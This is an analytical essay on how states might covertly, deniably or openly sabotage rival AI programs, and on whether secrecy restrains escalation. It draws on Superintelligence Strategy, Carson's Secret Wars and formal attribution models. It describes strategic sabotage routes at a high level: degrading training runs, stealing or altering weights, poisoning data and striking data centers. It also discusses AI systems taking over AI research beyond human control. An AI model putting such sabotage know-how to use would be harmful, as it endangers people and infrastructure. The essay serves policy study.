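# Covert, deniable and acknowledged attacks on AI programs as a means of controlling escalation

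## Secret, deniable and acknowledged attacks on AI projects

A state that fears a rival's progress in artificial intelligence (AI) could spy on the rival's developers, tamper with their software, wreck their equipment or bomb the buildings that house it. It could also choose how much to admit. Some scholars of covert intervention argue that secrecy keeps such clashes small, because it spares the rival's leaders public pressure to hit back. They worry about escalation, meaning a response that crosses a threshold the parties regard as significant, such as a missile strike in retaliation for a cyberattack.

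*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is the best-known treatment of such attacks on AI projects. Its authors are an AI safety researcher, a former chief executive of Google and the founder of the data company Scale AI. They predicted that states will sabotage any rival project that looks like a bid for dominance, and that much of this sabotage will be secret. They called this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

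### One attack told three ways

Suppose a company is two months into a training run, the weeks or months of computation that produce an AI model, and a rival government wants the model to fail.

In one version, the training run finishes but the model scores worse than the engineers forecast, so they look for bad data, faulty chips or a mistake in their own design. Nobody at the company suspects that a rival caused the trouble. This is a covert attack, one whose sponsor intends to stay hidden and does not acknowledge it. It is also covert degradation, because the harm is slow and the staff attribute it to ordinary faults. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training offers good cover for this, since the outcome of a run is hard to predict even when nobody interferes.

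Suppose instead that a fire guts the data center, newspapers and foreign ministries blame the rival within a day, and the rival denies it. This is a deniable attack, meaning that the sponsor arranged it to allow for denial, whether or not observers are certain who did it. If nearly everyone knows who sponsored the attack but the responsible government still refuses to confirm it, the attack is an open secret, which some studies call nominal covertness.

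Acknowledged force is an attack that the attacking state publicly claims. For example, a rival state fires missiles at a building that houses an AI project, and its president explains why on television that evening.

Whether anyone notices an attack and whether anyone knows who was behind it are separate questions, though people often confuse them. Everybody notices the fire, but who set it may stay in doubt for years. With the failed training run, an intelligence service with a source in the rival's government might learn of the plot before any engineer finds anything wrong. Attribution is the judgment of who carried out an attack, and a government can make it privately or announce it. Exposure occurs when the public learns of a covert attack or of its sponsor. A ministry may therefore be quite sure of the culprit while the press doesn't know that anything happened. Acknowledgement is a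 further step that only the sponsor can take.

### What an attacker can hit

Large AI models run on specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). A leading developer needs many thousands of these chips, which are kept in data centers. Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, describes data centers as hard to defend because they are big and immobile, and hard to replace because they are expensive and slow to build. They also need electricity and cooling on an industrial scale. A data center in Balakovo, Russia, owned by Sberbank, the country's largest bank, gets its energy from a nearby nuclear power plant, according to KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, so attacking its power supply would mean attacking a nuclear station.

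An attacker can also spoil a training run without damaging the building. Engineers protect a run by saving copies of the model as it trains, called checkpoints, and returning to the last good one after a fault. If the run crashes and they notice, they lose only the work done since that checkpoint. But an unnoticed fault passes into every later checkpoint, so they can lose more time to subtle damage than to an obvious failure.

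Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A thief who copies the weights gets the model, and the owner's copy still works. Altering the weights changes what the model does. Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* describes research which found that tampering with the underlying hardware could change a model's answers without the user noticing. Attackers can also tamper with training data and program code.

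Then there are the staff. They hold knowledge that no backup contains, and a rival may bribe or threaten them into helping.

An attacker who fears a future AI capability mostly wants to delay it, whichever part of the project the attack hits. The length of the delay may bear little relation to the amount of damage. A fire in a hall full of outdated chips may cost a great deal of money but set the research back very little.

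### Why a state might attack

Hendrycks and colleagues give two reasons, and both turn on superintelligence, their term for AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

One reason to attack is fear that the rival will succeed. They distinguish two degrees of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries in most contests without disturbing nuclear deterrence, for instance with a cyberweapon able to destroy a country's critical infrastructure in one attack. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also cancel its adversaries' nuclear deterrent, perhaps by locating their nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers. A government that expects to lose its deterrent may prefer to act while it still has one. They cite precedents for this thinking: the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, and Bertrand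 Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

The other reason is fear that the rival will lose control of what it builds. The authors worry most about AI systems that take over AI research. They imagine one system that does world-class research at 100 times human pace, copied 10,000 times. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year. They think that people who started such a process at full speed would probably lose control of it. Other states would then suffer from an accident they had no part in.

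A state worried about a rival's very powerful AI system sees danger whether the rival keeps or loses control of it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, names the same two motives. It adds that the fear of lost control would outlast a political settlement, because two powers that had credibly promised not to dominate each other might still rush ahead for economic reasons and build something neither could control.

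A state's motive for attacking an AI project may affect whether it wants the attack kept secret. If it fears being overtaken, it can be content for the rival's engineers to blame themselves for the failure. A state that fears an uncontrolled AI system has some reason to acknowledge the attack, because engineers who think they have hit an ordinary fault will repair it and start again.

### The escalation ladder

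Strategists describe a series of increasingly grave hostile acts as a ladder. Hendrycks and colleagues offer an example for AI, with named thresholds between the rungs. The table lists the acts from mildest to gravest.

| Position on the ladder | Actions placed there |
|---|---|
| Below the covert sabotage threshold | Spying on developers' workplace messages, personal devices and facilities |
| Past the covert sabotage threshold | Theft of model weights; hidden attacks that degrade training runs; cyberattacks that make GPUs fail more often |
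| Past the overt sabotage threshold | Cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that serve them; deletion of code |
| Past the kinetic threshold | Physical attacks on data centers or those power plants |
| Broader hostilities | Large attacks on many data centers; threats against assets unrelated to AI |

The authors expect states to escalate when subtler means prove too limited, though they consider physical attacks on data centers "likely unnecessary". They say some covert cyberattacks could badly disrupt a project "with minimal diplomatic fallout". They offer little evidence that governments would react so mildly, beyond a comparison with Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment equipment.

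In this scheme, "overt" describes damage that the victim can see, whether or not the attacker admits responsibility. A cyberattack that shuts down a cooling system is overt sabotage even if nobody ever learns who ordered it, and the imagined data center fire would count as a physical attack whether the rival denied it or boasted of it. The ladder has no separate rung for acknowledged attacks. Oddly, it also places the theft of weights beside sabotage, although theft damages nothing.

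Barnett and Scher sketch a shorter escalation ladder that rises from cyberattacks and model poisoning to the destruction of data centers or chip supply chains. They think the threat of sabotage alone might be enough to hold back development. For stability, they want to avoid large jumps in severity between responses and to have clear ways to de-escalate. In their comparison of four possible futures, they rate the risk of war as high in the one where states threaten each other's projects and as moderate in the one closest to today's. Hendrycks and colleagues want the powers to explain the ladder to one another in advance so that nobody misreads an attack. Critics dispute whether hidden sabotage can fit into such an arrangement.

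### Who is watching

At least four audiences matter, and each may know something different.

The target's leaders decide whether to retaliate. They usually have the best information about the attack, since their own agencies can examine the damage. If they work out what happened and say nothing in public, they have begun to cooperate with the attacker without communicating, which scholars call tacit collusion.

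Domestic pressure, the demand for retaliation from a leader's own public, press and hawkish politicians, can make restraint politically difficult. The spoiled training run creates no such pressure because these people don't know an attack took place. After the missile strike, the leader faces it within the hour.

The attacker's public can reward its government for an open strike or punish it for a reckless one, but it can't do either if the strike stays secret. The last audience is third states, including allies that either side may need and other AI powers that may wonder whether their own projects are next. A government that wants to warn those powers off has to let them know somehow that it was responsible.

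### The public record so far

By early December 2026, no public report had identified a state that had sabotaged the training run of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day. Companies and officials have instead alleged copying and eavesdropping. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic accused seven laboratories in China of extracting the abilities of its Claude models and attributed more than 151 million exchanges to the technology group Alibaba alone, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, called state espionage against AI companies a reality. He pointed to the arrest of an OpenAI employee on a charge of bugging a conference room, but Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* noted that he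 did not call that case state-sponsored.

The nearest public case is from the war between Russia and Ukraine. Over four days in October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit three data centers belonging to Yandex, the Russian search and technology company, in the Ryazan, Kaluga and Vladimir regions, according to ABC News' *Ukraine steps up strikes on Russia's tech infrastructure* (2026). The three sites had housed all of the supercomputers Yandex used to train its AI models. Drones then hit the Sberbank site at Balakovo. The Russian public noticed at once, because users in dozens of cities could not order taxis or reach banking services.

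Kyiv openly claimed the Ryazan attack. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy called it a response to Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers but withheld operational details, as UNN's *They struck our data centers, so we responded* reported. His statement indicated that the data center was the intended target, which was not clear from the fire alone. The site occupies part of a former machine-tool factory with links to the defense industry, and Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers* did not establish whether the drones were aimed at the factory or the computers.

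Although the attack was visible and the attacker had acknowledged it, accounts of the damage to Russian AI conflicted. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) judged that fire and smoke had probably damaged all three of Yandex's supercomputers badly. Eleven days later, The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) reported Yandex's announcement that all three were unharmed, had been moved somewhere safer and would continue training language models. Yandex had an obvious interest in saying so. The damage to ordinary computing is less in doubt. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) reported that the facilities hit in October made up roughly 11% of Russia's data center capacity, and that Yandex conceded the permanent loss of about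 3% of the affected cloud customers' data.

These strikes provide little evidence about secrecy, and not much more about escalation between AI powers. Ukraine acknowledged them and gave retaliation in kind as its motive, rather than fear of a Russian superintelligence. The two countries had been at open war for more than four years and had already bombed each other's refineries, power stations and ports, so there were few thresholds left to cross. Russia is also not a frontier developer. Sberbank estimates that Russia is up to nine months behind the leaders, while a Kremlin-aligned university that the Council on Foreign Relations cites estimates as much as three to five years. Iranian drones had struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain that March, but those attacks also took place in wartime, and their targets were commercial cloud services.

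The lack of a known covert attack on an AI project is weak evidence that none has happened. A hidden attack on a training run succeeds when the victim blames its own equipment, and a government or company that discovered one might keep quiet. Evidence on how secrecy would work against AI projects therefore has to come from other fields, such as Cold War interventions, cyber operations, experiments with voters and officials, and above all the sabotage of weapons programs. Barnett and Scher list American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program, American cyber sabotage of North Korea's, and Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's. They also warn that past sabotage typically took place in wartime, and that destroying data centers would be a dramatic escalation from current relations between the United States and China.

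## Why secrecy might restrain retaliation

The fullest argument that secrecy restrains retaliation is political scientist Austin Carson's *Secret Wars* (2018), a study of powerful states that secretly took part in foreign wars, from the Spanish Civil War to the American occupation of Iraq. Governments that caught a rival fighting in secret often helped to keep the secret, as American leaders did when Soviet pilots fought American pilots over Korea. Carson concluded that they did so because both governments feared a bigger war, which was easier to avoid if their publics did not know how far the fighting had already gone.

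### Carson's argument

Carson starts with rival powers involved in the same local war. Each wants something from it, but neither wants large-scale escalation, by which he means a war that spreads across a region or becomes a large, open fight between the major powers. They therefore observe limits, such as a border their troops don't cross. Eventually one of them breaks a limit, by accident or to gain an advantage, and the other has to decide how to react.

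If an attack on an AI program is public, politicians and newspapers call for revenge, and a leader who holds back looks weak to voters and foreign governments. Retaliation puts the attacking government under the same pressure, and a small war can grow with each exchange. If the attack stays secret, the targeted government can still retaliate, but it can also choose a mild response or none.

Major powers almost always detect one another's covert interventions, according to Carson, so the injured government usually knows what its rival has done. It can then expose the rival or stay quiet. Exposure would embarrass the rival, but it would also rouse the government's own hawks and partly deprive it of control over the decision. In an interview with E-International Relations, *Austin Carson* (2019), he added that publicizing a breach suggests to the other side that the exposer cares little about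 the limits. A government that wants to keep the war small therefore has its own reasons to stay quiet. The two sides end up colluding tacitly, which requires no negotiation and no trust beyond a shared fear of a larger war.

Carson borrows two terms from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared everyday social life to a theater. Everyone, including the public at home, can see events on the "frontstage", while only the performers, here the rival governments, can see events "backstage". In an earlier article, *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015), Carson described the backstage as a place where adversaries can exceed the limits on a war without creating strong pressure to escalate further.

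Carson thinks governments learned this from the First World War, which showed them how easily a regional war could spread. Aircraft and submarines then made it easier to use force anonymously. Sam Winter-Levy, reviewing his book in *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (2019), notes that Carson only briefly suggests a similar role for cyber technology.

Carson also sees a drawback. A state that expects its rival to keep quiet runs less risk by intervening, so it may intervene more often. If the same holds for sabotage of AI projects, secrecy could make attacks more common even as it makes each one less dangerous.

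### Protection from domestic pressure

On this account, secrecy could restrain retaliation by keeping a leader's own public uninvolved and by showing the rival government that the attacker wants to limit the conflict.

The domestic part rests on the older idea of audience costs, the political damage leaders suffer at home when they back down in a dispute. James Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) models a crisis as a contest of endurance in which each leader decides at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. Audience costs grow as the public confrontation goes on, so a leader who could have retreated with little damage at the start may find retreat too damaging later. A confrontation that the public never sees should create no audience costs.

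Audience costs, in the strict sense, fall on a leader who takes a public stand and then abandons it. A government that has said nothing about its data centers could let an attack on one pass with less political damage than a government that has promised to answer any such attack. Public warnings intended to deter sabotage could therefore make an exposed attack harder to ignore.

Face-saving is the related effort to avoid a visible loss of standing. In *Denying the Obvious*, Bloch and McManus (2024) give the example of a professor who bans outside reading in class. The professor can pretend not to notice a student reading on a phone, but not one holding up a newspaper. A government can likewise pretend not to know about an attack that nobody has claimed. Bloch and McManus add that an open attack can look like a deliberate dare, and that it can humiliate people, who then value revenge more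 and worry less about its consequences. They think a denial may reduce both effects because it suggests that the attacker did not intend a public insult.

Secrecy may also protect the attacking government from domestic pressure to escalate. In her introduction to *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020), a discussion of Carson's book, Stacie Goddard points out that people at home might push an intervening government to do more, even at the risk of catastrophic war.

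### A signal to the rival

The rival's leaders see both the attack and the attacker's effort to hide it. Secrecy usually puts the attacker at a disadvantage. Abram Shulsky, in a review also titled *Secret Wars* (2019), explains that a covert intervener may have to send a smaller force with fewer weapons, supply it less efficiently and give up the credit for standing by its allies. The rival can infer that a government willing to accept these disadvantages wants to win but wants even more to avoid a larger war. Carson called the intervener's message a "blend of moderate resolve and moderate restraint". If the rival then says nothing in public, it shows similar restraint.

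In his reply to the roundtable, Carson said the signal sent by acting covertly can work whatever the public mood on either side. He pointed to the preceding year's clashes between the United States and Iran, when observers took covert responses as a wish to de-escalate and open ones as an invitation to a wider conflict. Bloch and McManus expect the signal to matter mostly to elites, who know how such operations work.

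Either mechanism can fail without the other. If a newspaper reveals the attack, secrecy no longer protects the target's leader from domestic pressure, but the attacker's continued silence may still show that it wants no wider fight. If the target never discovers the attack, its leader feels no pressure but also receives no signal. The spoiled training run described earlier is an example, and the restraint could end when the target finds out.

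### Whether the target understands

Much of the earlier research treated secrecy as an alternative to signaling, on the view that publicity makes a threat credible. Carson and Yarhi-Milo (2017) disagreed in *Covert Communication*. They asked whether the target of a covert act can understand its message and has reason to believe it. They argued that adversaries and local allies tend to observe covert action and share rough conventions for interpreting it.

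As for belief, they named three things that make a covert act a credible sign of resolve, meaning determination to stand firm:

- The sponsor spends money and equipment that it can't recover.
- It accepts the risk that the other side will escalate in return.
- Its leader takes a political risk at home, for instance by defying opponents of the operation.

A study of declassified records of Soviet and American interventions in Angola and Afghanistan found that adversaries and local partners noticed covert aid and drew conclusions from it about the sponsor's resolve.

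Lindsey O'Rourke, in *Article Review 76* (2017), found Carson and Yarhi-Milo's case convincing overall but noted that open action demands more of an attacker in all three of the ways they describe. A target might therefore take a covert attack as a sign that the attacker is half-hearted. She had counted 66 covert American attempts at regime change during the Cold War and only 6 overt ones. In many of the covert cases, such as Guatemala in 1954, American leaders knew that an invasion was more likely to succeed but thought the stakes too low to justify one. Carson and Yarhi-Milo answer that when a leader can't realistically act in the open, observers compare the covert act with diplomacy or doing nothing, and it looks determined by comparison. O'Rourke asked how constrained a leader must be before this holds, and how a target would know that the operation was meant as a message.

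The intent behind covert sabotage of an AI program may be hard for the target to read. A rival can see when arms shipments to a rebel army grow, but a corrupted training run looks the same whether the attacker is demanding that the project stop, threatening to bomb it next or simply trying to gain a few weeks. Carson and Yarhi-Milo hoped that their framework for covert signaling would help explain newer methods such as covert cyberattacks. But Carson believes that leaders took much of the twentieth century to learn how to use secrecy to control escalation, and rivals over AI have had little time to develop conventions of their own.

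### Applying the theory to AI

Carson wrote about sustained covert campaigns in wars that had already begun. He told E-International Relations that states often have other reasons for secrecy in peacetime covert action and in isolated raids where no other major power is involved. Peacetime sabotage of another state's AI laboratory therefore falls outside the cases his theory was built to explain. The theory might still apply if both governments fear a larger war, the target can detect the attack, few others can reveal it, and the public would demand force if it knew.

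Two nuclear-armed governments have strong reason to fear a larger war. However, John Schuessler argued in Goddard's roundtable that the powers in Carson's cases cared enough to intervene but could accept losing. When nothing seems worse than losing, fear of escalation no longer restrains a government. His example was a war between the United States and China over Taiwan. A race for superintelligence could be another, if the target believes that the winner will be able to disarm it permanently. Such a government would not need public pressure to retaliate. It might respond severely to an attack that only its intelligence service knew about, especially if it thought the lost time would decide the race. It would have much less reason to do so over a fault that delayed its program by three weeks.

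Schuessler also asked why a large war would be so hard to avoid if it would plainly be disastrous for everyone. Carson replied that escalation can be unintended, and that leaders who don't want a large war may still fear that repeated retaliation will lead to one. That is a fair answer when the stakes are moderate, but it doesn't address the case of a leader who would choose the larger war over permanent defeat.

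Detection is also less certain with AI than in the wars Carson studied. Foreign pilots and weapons leave traces that intelligence agencies know how to look for, whereas a model's poor performance may have many innocent explanations. A target that hasn't noticed an attack can't collude in keeping it secret. If it later discovers a year of tampering, it may feel more aggrieved than it would have over any single incident. Fear of hidden sabotage could also lead a government to blame a rival for a genuine fault, and the rival would struggle to prove its innocence.

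A government that wants to keep quiet about an attack needs others who know about it to keep quiet too. Jessica Weeks noted in the roundtable that Carson expects a state to collude when other informed parties are colluding, but that he doesn't explain why those others would keep quiet. Winter-Levy pointed out that smartphones, commercial satellite images and private investigators have made exposure more common. He cited Bellingcat, a group of researchers who apparently identified the Russian agents sent to poison the former spy Sergei Skripal in Britain. In an attack on an AI project, the company's staff and customers could also be sources.

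Carson's assumption that the public tends to favor retaliation is most plausible in a war, when soldiers are dying. It is less clear that voters would demand missile strikes over a company's ruined training run. If they would not, secrecy would spare the target's leader very little public pressure to retaliate, though an open attack would also be less dangerous. Voters would probably react more strongly to an attack that killed engineers or blacked out a city.

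Weeks thinks Carson's account of a leader who intervenes in secret fits autocracies better than democracies, because an autocrat depends less on public support and his key supporters know what he is really doing. When a one-party state is the target, censors can keep an attack out of the news, which makes silence easier. But the officials who could remove the leader will probably still hear about the attack, and some of them may be hawks. Carson says that leaders of all kinds can fear pressure from elites as well as from the masses. Secrecy may therefore be easier to keep in a one-party state but protect its leader only from the public, which he fears less than he fears these officials.

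### Whether leaders fear hawkish publics

Audience costs are hard to observe. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, describe why many researchers had given up on measuring them. If the costs were large, leaders would foresee them and never back down, so nobody would observe them. Some researchers call them the "dark matter" of political science. Bloch and McManus see indirect evidence in how governments sometimes hide covert attacks on their country from their own people, which suggests that they regard public opinion as a constraint. But a government might hide an attack for other reasons, such as embarrassment at having failed to prevent it.

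Weeks doubted that secrecy helps leaders as much as Carson supposes. Many scholars think that leaders care most about staying in office, and a democratic leader who responds only in secret seems to be doing nothing while a rival attacks. If the response leaks, voters may resent that the leader evaded checks and balances, even if they would have supported the action. She observed that Carson's book has only one major case of a democracy intervening covertly without also running an open operation: American aid to the Afghan resistance from 1980, when the public did not much want war anyway.

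Carson conceded that leaders' motives are more complex than his theory allows, though he guessed that starting a very large war is seldom a good way to stay in office. He also accepted that covert action can look like inaction, a point he said he had not developed at length. A leader can avoid this by pairing the hidden operation with a milder public one, or by briefing hawkish legislators behind closed doors, as in Carson's example of secret cyber retaliation. Either way, hawks must still accept less than they might have demanded after a public attack.

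Weeks suggested that regime type might explain much of the link between danger and secrecy, because autocrats may be both more willing to take military risks and better able to keep secrets. Carson answered that regime type can't account for the pattern, since Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States all used covert intervention. By the book's own count, which Schuessler cited in his review, the theory correctly explains 12 of the 16 interventions it covers.

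Dan Reiter, the third reviewer, objected that a covert intervention has to be fairly small, because a government can't hide a large army, so states choose secrecy when a small effort will do. China could not have driven American forces out of North Korea with an operation small enough to conceal. So some covert interventions may have stayed limited because they were small rather than because they were secret. The same caution applies to attacks on AI programs, since causing a subtle fault in a training run differs from bombing a data center in much more than visibility.

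### Other reasons to hide an attack

Carson observed that leaders use secrecy for many political problems. Most earlier scholars thought that democratic leaders hid military action from doves, meaning voters who would oppose it, rather than from hawks. Schuessler suggested that leaders may hide it from both, if the public is too reluctant before a war and too belligerent once it has begun. Carson agreed that timing matters. This complicates the case of AI projects, because a state that attacks one in peacetime may be hiding the attack mainly from voters who don't want a conflict at all.

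Michael Poznansky, a political scientist at the US Naval War College, emphasizes international law. States have accepted a principle of non-intervention in one another's affairs, and openly breaking it brings what a Cato Institute podcast with him calls "hypocrisy costs". A government without a legal justification can avoid these costs by acting covertly. Oddly, a principle against intervention may therefore encourage covert intervention, as the Lawfare Podcast's *Covert Action, Regime Change and International Law with Michael Poznansky* pointed out. The 2003 invasion of Iraq is hard for his argument to explain. Responsible Statecraft (2021) observed that the argument would predict a covert operation, since the Bush administration had no authorization from the UN Security Council, yet the administration invaded openly.

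Shulsky thinks Carson underplays a government's fear of looking weak abroad. A state that wants to respond moderately may act covertly so that allies and enemies don't judge its resolve by the size of its response. It may also ignore a rival's attack, because complaining and then doing little would make it look weak. Carson doesn't claim that escalation control is the "master cause" of secrecy in war, and he accepts that several motives can operate at once.

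Practical reasons alone could explain why an attacker keeps AI sabotage secret. In the wars Carson studied, hiding an intervention usually made it less effective, and the rival could take that loss of effectiveness as a sign of restraint. But covertly degrading a training run works only while the engineers don't suspect it. Once they do, they can return to an earlier checkpoint and cut off the attacker's access. A target that discovers the tampering therefore has little reason to take its secrecy as a sign of restraint, since an attacker willing to escalate would have hidden it too.

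## What formal models say an attacker loses by hiding

An attack on one AI project can discourage others only if the people planning them know that someone attacked it and why. A government that bombs a data center and says so warns every future builder, and it also commits itself publicly, because it will look weak if it ignores the next project. If Carson is right, a hidden attack is less likely to start a fight, but it deters only those who recognize it as an attack. Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, consider this a key weakness of deniable attacks, which can damage an adversary's capabilities but often do little on their own to deter or coerce.

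Political scientists and economists have studied this trade-off with formal models. In a formal model, the researcher gives each government a few choices, assigns a value to every outcome and works out what each government would do if it expected the others to choose well. The main models are about cyberattacks, secret diplomacy and limited conflict rather than AI, and none covers the whole trade-off.

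### A worked example

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose that doing nothing is worth 0 to the attacker and that retaliation would subtract 100. An open strike is worth 50 before any retaliation, made up of 30 for the delay it causes and 20 for deterring other projects. The target retaliates with probability 0.6, so the expected loss from retaliation is 60. That gives the strike an expected value of −10, so the attacker would do better to leave the project alone.

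A covert attack is worth only 15, because it causes a shorter delay and deters nobody. If it stays hidden from the public, the target retaliates with probability 0.05, since its intelligence service may still work out what happened. If the attack is exposed, that probability rises to 0.5. With e as the chance of exposure, the attacker can expect:

15 − 100 × [0.05 × (1 − e) + 0.5 × e] = 10 − 45e

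The covert attack is better than doing nothing if e, the probability of exposure, is below about 22%, and better than the open strike if e is below about 44%. Between those figures, it is better than the open strike but worse than doing nothing. An official who has already decided to attack and compares only the two methods would therefore accept up to twice the risk of exposure at which doing nothing becomes the better choice.

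The example assumes that an exposed covert attack is slightly less likely to bring retaliation than an open strike, perhaps because a denial makes the attack less insulting. Retaliation could instead be more likely, because the target's public may be angrier about an attack the rival lied about, and its leaders may fear more sabotage they haven't found. The table shows how the answer changes as retaliation after exposure becomes more likely.

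| Chance of retaliation after exposure | Covert attack beats doing nothing if e is below | Covert attack beats open strike if e is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22% | 44% |
| 0.6 (same as an open strike) | 18% | 36% |
| 0.8 | 13% | 27% |
| 1.0 | 11% | 21% |

Even if exposure made retaliation certain, the covert attack would be better for the attacker than doing nothing as long as the chance of exposure was below about 11%. An attacker that is sure of its secrecy can therefore ignore how the target would react, and if its confidence is misplaced, it may launch an attack it should have rejected.

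Retaliation can also vary in severity. In experiments with cadets at the US Military Academy, Sukin and Hedgecock found that deniable attacks made retaliation more likely but less intense. Suppose the probability of retaliation after exposure is 0.8, but the attacker loses only 50 if it happens. The expected loss after exposure is then 40, compared with 50 in the original example, and the covert attack is better than doing nothing as long as the chance of exposure is below 29%. So even if exposure makes retaliation more likely, hiding isn't necessarily a mistake.

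The value of deterrence matters as much. The open strike would beat a covert attack that was certain to stay hidden only if deterring other projects were worth more than 40, twice the assumed figure. A value that high might be realistic for a state that expects a dozen more projects, but hardly for one with a single serious rival.

All of these numbers are assumptions, and other reasonable ones would reverse the ranking. Deterring a project before it starts is hard to value. The chance of exposure is also hard to estimate, because operations that stayed hidden are missing from the record. Even the delay caused by a well-documented attack is open to dispute. The arithmetic also counts retaliation as a single loss, though the attacker might respond to it and begin a longer exchange.

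Leaders may not reason this way. A president might refuse to accept any risk of war with a nuclear power, whatever the expected value, or might order a covert attack because an intelligence agency has a plan ready and the air force doesn't. The example is most useful for showing advisers which assumption they disagree about, such as the chance of exposure.

### When the victim can't be sure who did it

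The example took the chances of retaliation as given. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, derive them from what the victim knows. In their model, the victim tries to deter attacks by threatening to retaliate against whoever attacks it. The attackers gain nothing from being identified, so the model includes the benefit of hiding but leaves out the lost chance to warn other builders.

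At most one of several potential attackers gets an opportunity to strike. It knows how much it would gain, but the victim doesn't. The victim then sees evidence that may point to the culprit, point to an innocent state or show nothing unusual. It benefits from retaliating against the culprit but is harmed by hitting the wrong state, so it retaliates only when it is confident enough of who attacked. If the benefit of successful retaliation is a quarter of the harm from a mistake, for instance, the victim must be more than 75% sure.

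Each attacker strikes if its gain exceeds the harm it expects from the extra retaliation the attack would bring. Only the extra retaliation counts, which matters for AI because a state that expects blame whenever a training run goes wrong, guilty or not, has less to lose by attacking.

Baliga and colleagues distinguish three errors in attribution:

- **Detection failure:** The victim misses a real attack. While Stuxnet was damaging Iran's centrifuges, the Iranians suspected faulty parts, incompetent engineering or sabotage from within.
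- **Misidentification:** The victim blames the wrong party. In 1998 the United States attributed intrusions into military networks to Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to originate. The hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.
- **False alarm:** The victim sees an attack where there was none. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt on its voter database, which turned out to be a test by hackers whom the party's Michigan branch had hired.

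All three could occur with AI. The spoiled training run in the earlier illustration is a detection failure, and a government that blames a rival for a genuine hardware fault has raised a false alarm.

The model's main result is that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others attack more often, even though they have no agreement with it. After every incident, the victim suspects the aggressive attacker more and the others less, so the others face less retaliation. In an extension where one attacker can imitate others, it prefers to imitate states that are aggressive, easy to detect and easy to identify. According to American officials, Russia's military intelligence service used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics, at a time when North Korea was already notorious for hacking.

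If several governments want to slow the leading AI developer, the most obvious suspect may be blamed for an attack by one of the others. Hiding reduces the risk to the attacker partly by shifting it to another government. It may also start a conflict between two governments, neither of which carried out the attack.

Some improvements in attribution help prevent such attacks. In the model, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence, because each remaining alarm is more believable. A company that better understands its own ordinary faults therefore helps its government deter sabotage. Detecting more attacks also helps if the victim can trace the additional attacks about as well as the ones it already detected.

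But better detection can backfire when the newly detected attacks are especially hard to trace. Baliga and colleagues construct a case in which Iran tries to deter Israel and Saudi Arabia. At first Iran misses a third of their attacks but retaliates for the rest, and Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%. Then Iran learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss look like Saudi attacks. Evidence that used to prove Saudi guilt could now point to either country, so Iran stops acting on it. Saudi Arabia then attacks more often, which casts doubt on the evidence against Israel too. Eventually Iran stops retaliating altogether, and both countries attack whenever they can. The best-hidden sabotage of a training run would probably also be the hardest to trace, so a government that learned to detect it could face the same problem.

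Seeking too much certainty can also weaken deterrence. In another example, American investigators discover a snippet of code that only North Korea uses. When a later attack lacks the snippet, they doubt that North Korea was responsible and retaliate less readily. As a result, North Korea attacks at a third of its opportunities instead of a quarter.

In the model, a victim government can reduce attacks by committing in advance to retaliate more often than it would later want to, for example by giving military commanders standing authority. But it shouldn't promise harsher retaliation after every incident, and it may do best to promise less when attribution is very uncertain. Having a milder weapon can weaken deterrence, because the government is tempted to use it in doubtful cases where it would otherwise have hit harder. If governments do answer deniable attacks more mildly, potential saboteurs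 have less to fear.

### What concealment costs the attacker

The covert attack in the example caused less delay than the open strike. In *Costly Concealment*, Yoder and Spaniel (2022) give a general reason why secrecy weakens a policy. Officials have to talk to one another to plan and carry out anything complicated, and outsiders may overhear them. A government can reduce that risk by monitoring its staff and restricting who talks to whom, but doing so makes the policy less effective. An agency that tells only a few people about an operation against an AI laboratory may leave out the specialist who would have noticed a mistake.

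In the model in the supplementary appendix, a hostile government chooses a level of secrecy, s, between 0 and 1. Its policy is worth 1 − αs, where α measures how badly secrecy damages it. The policy escapes notice with probability s(1 − t), where t measures how transparent the government is. If the rival would punish a hostile policy it saw but otherwise do nothing, the hostile government does best by setting s at 1/(2α), which halves the policy's value.

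With α at 1 and t at 0.2, for example, the policy escapes notice 40% of the time and is worth 0.5 when it does, so the government's expected gain is 0.2 before subtracting the cost of running the operation. If t rises to 0.6, the policy escapes notice only 20% of the time and the expected gain falls to 0.1. The figure of one half depends on the assumption that each added unit of secrecy reduces the policy's value by the same amount, which may not hold for real operations. Secrecy may even make sabotage more effective when it works only while engineers suspect nothing.

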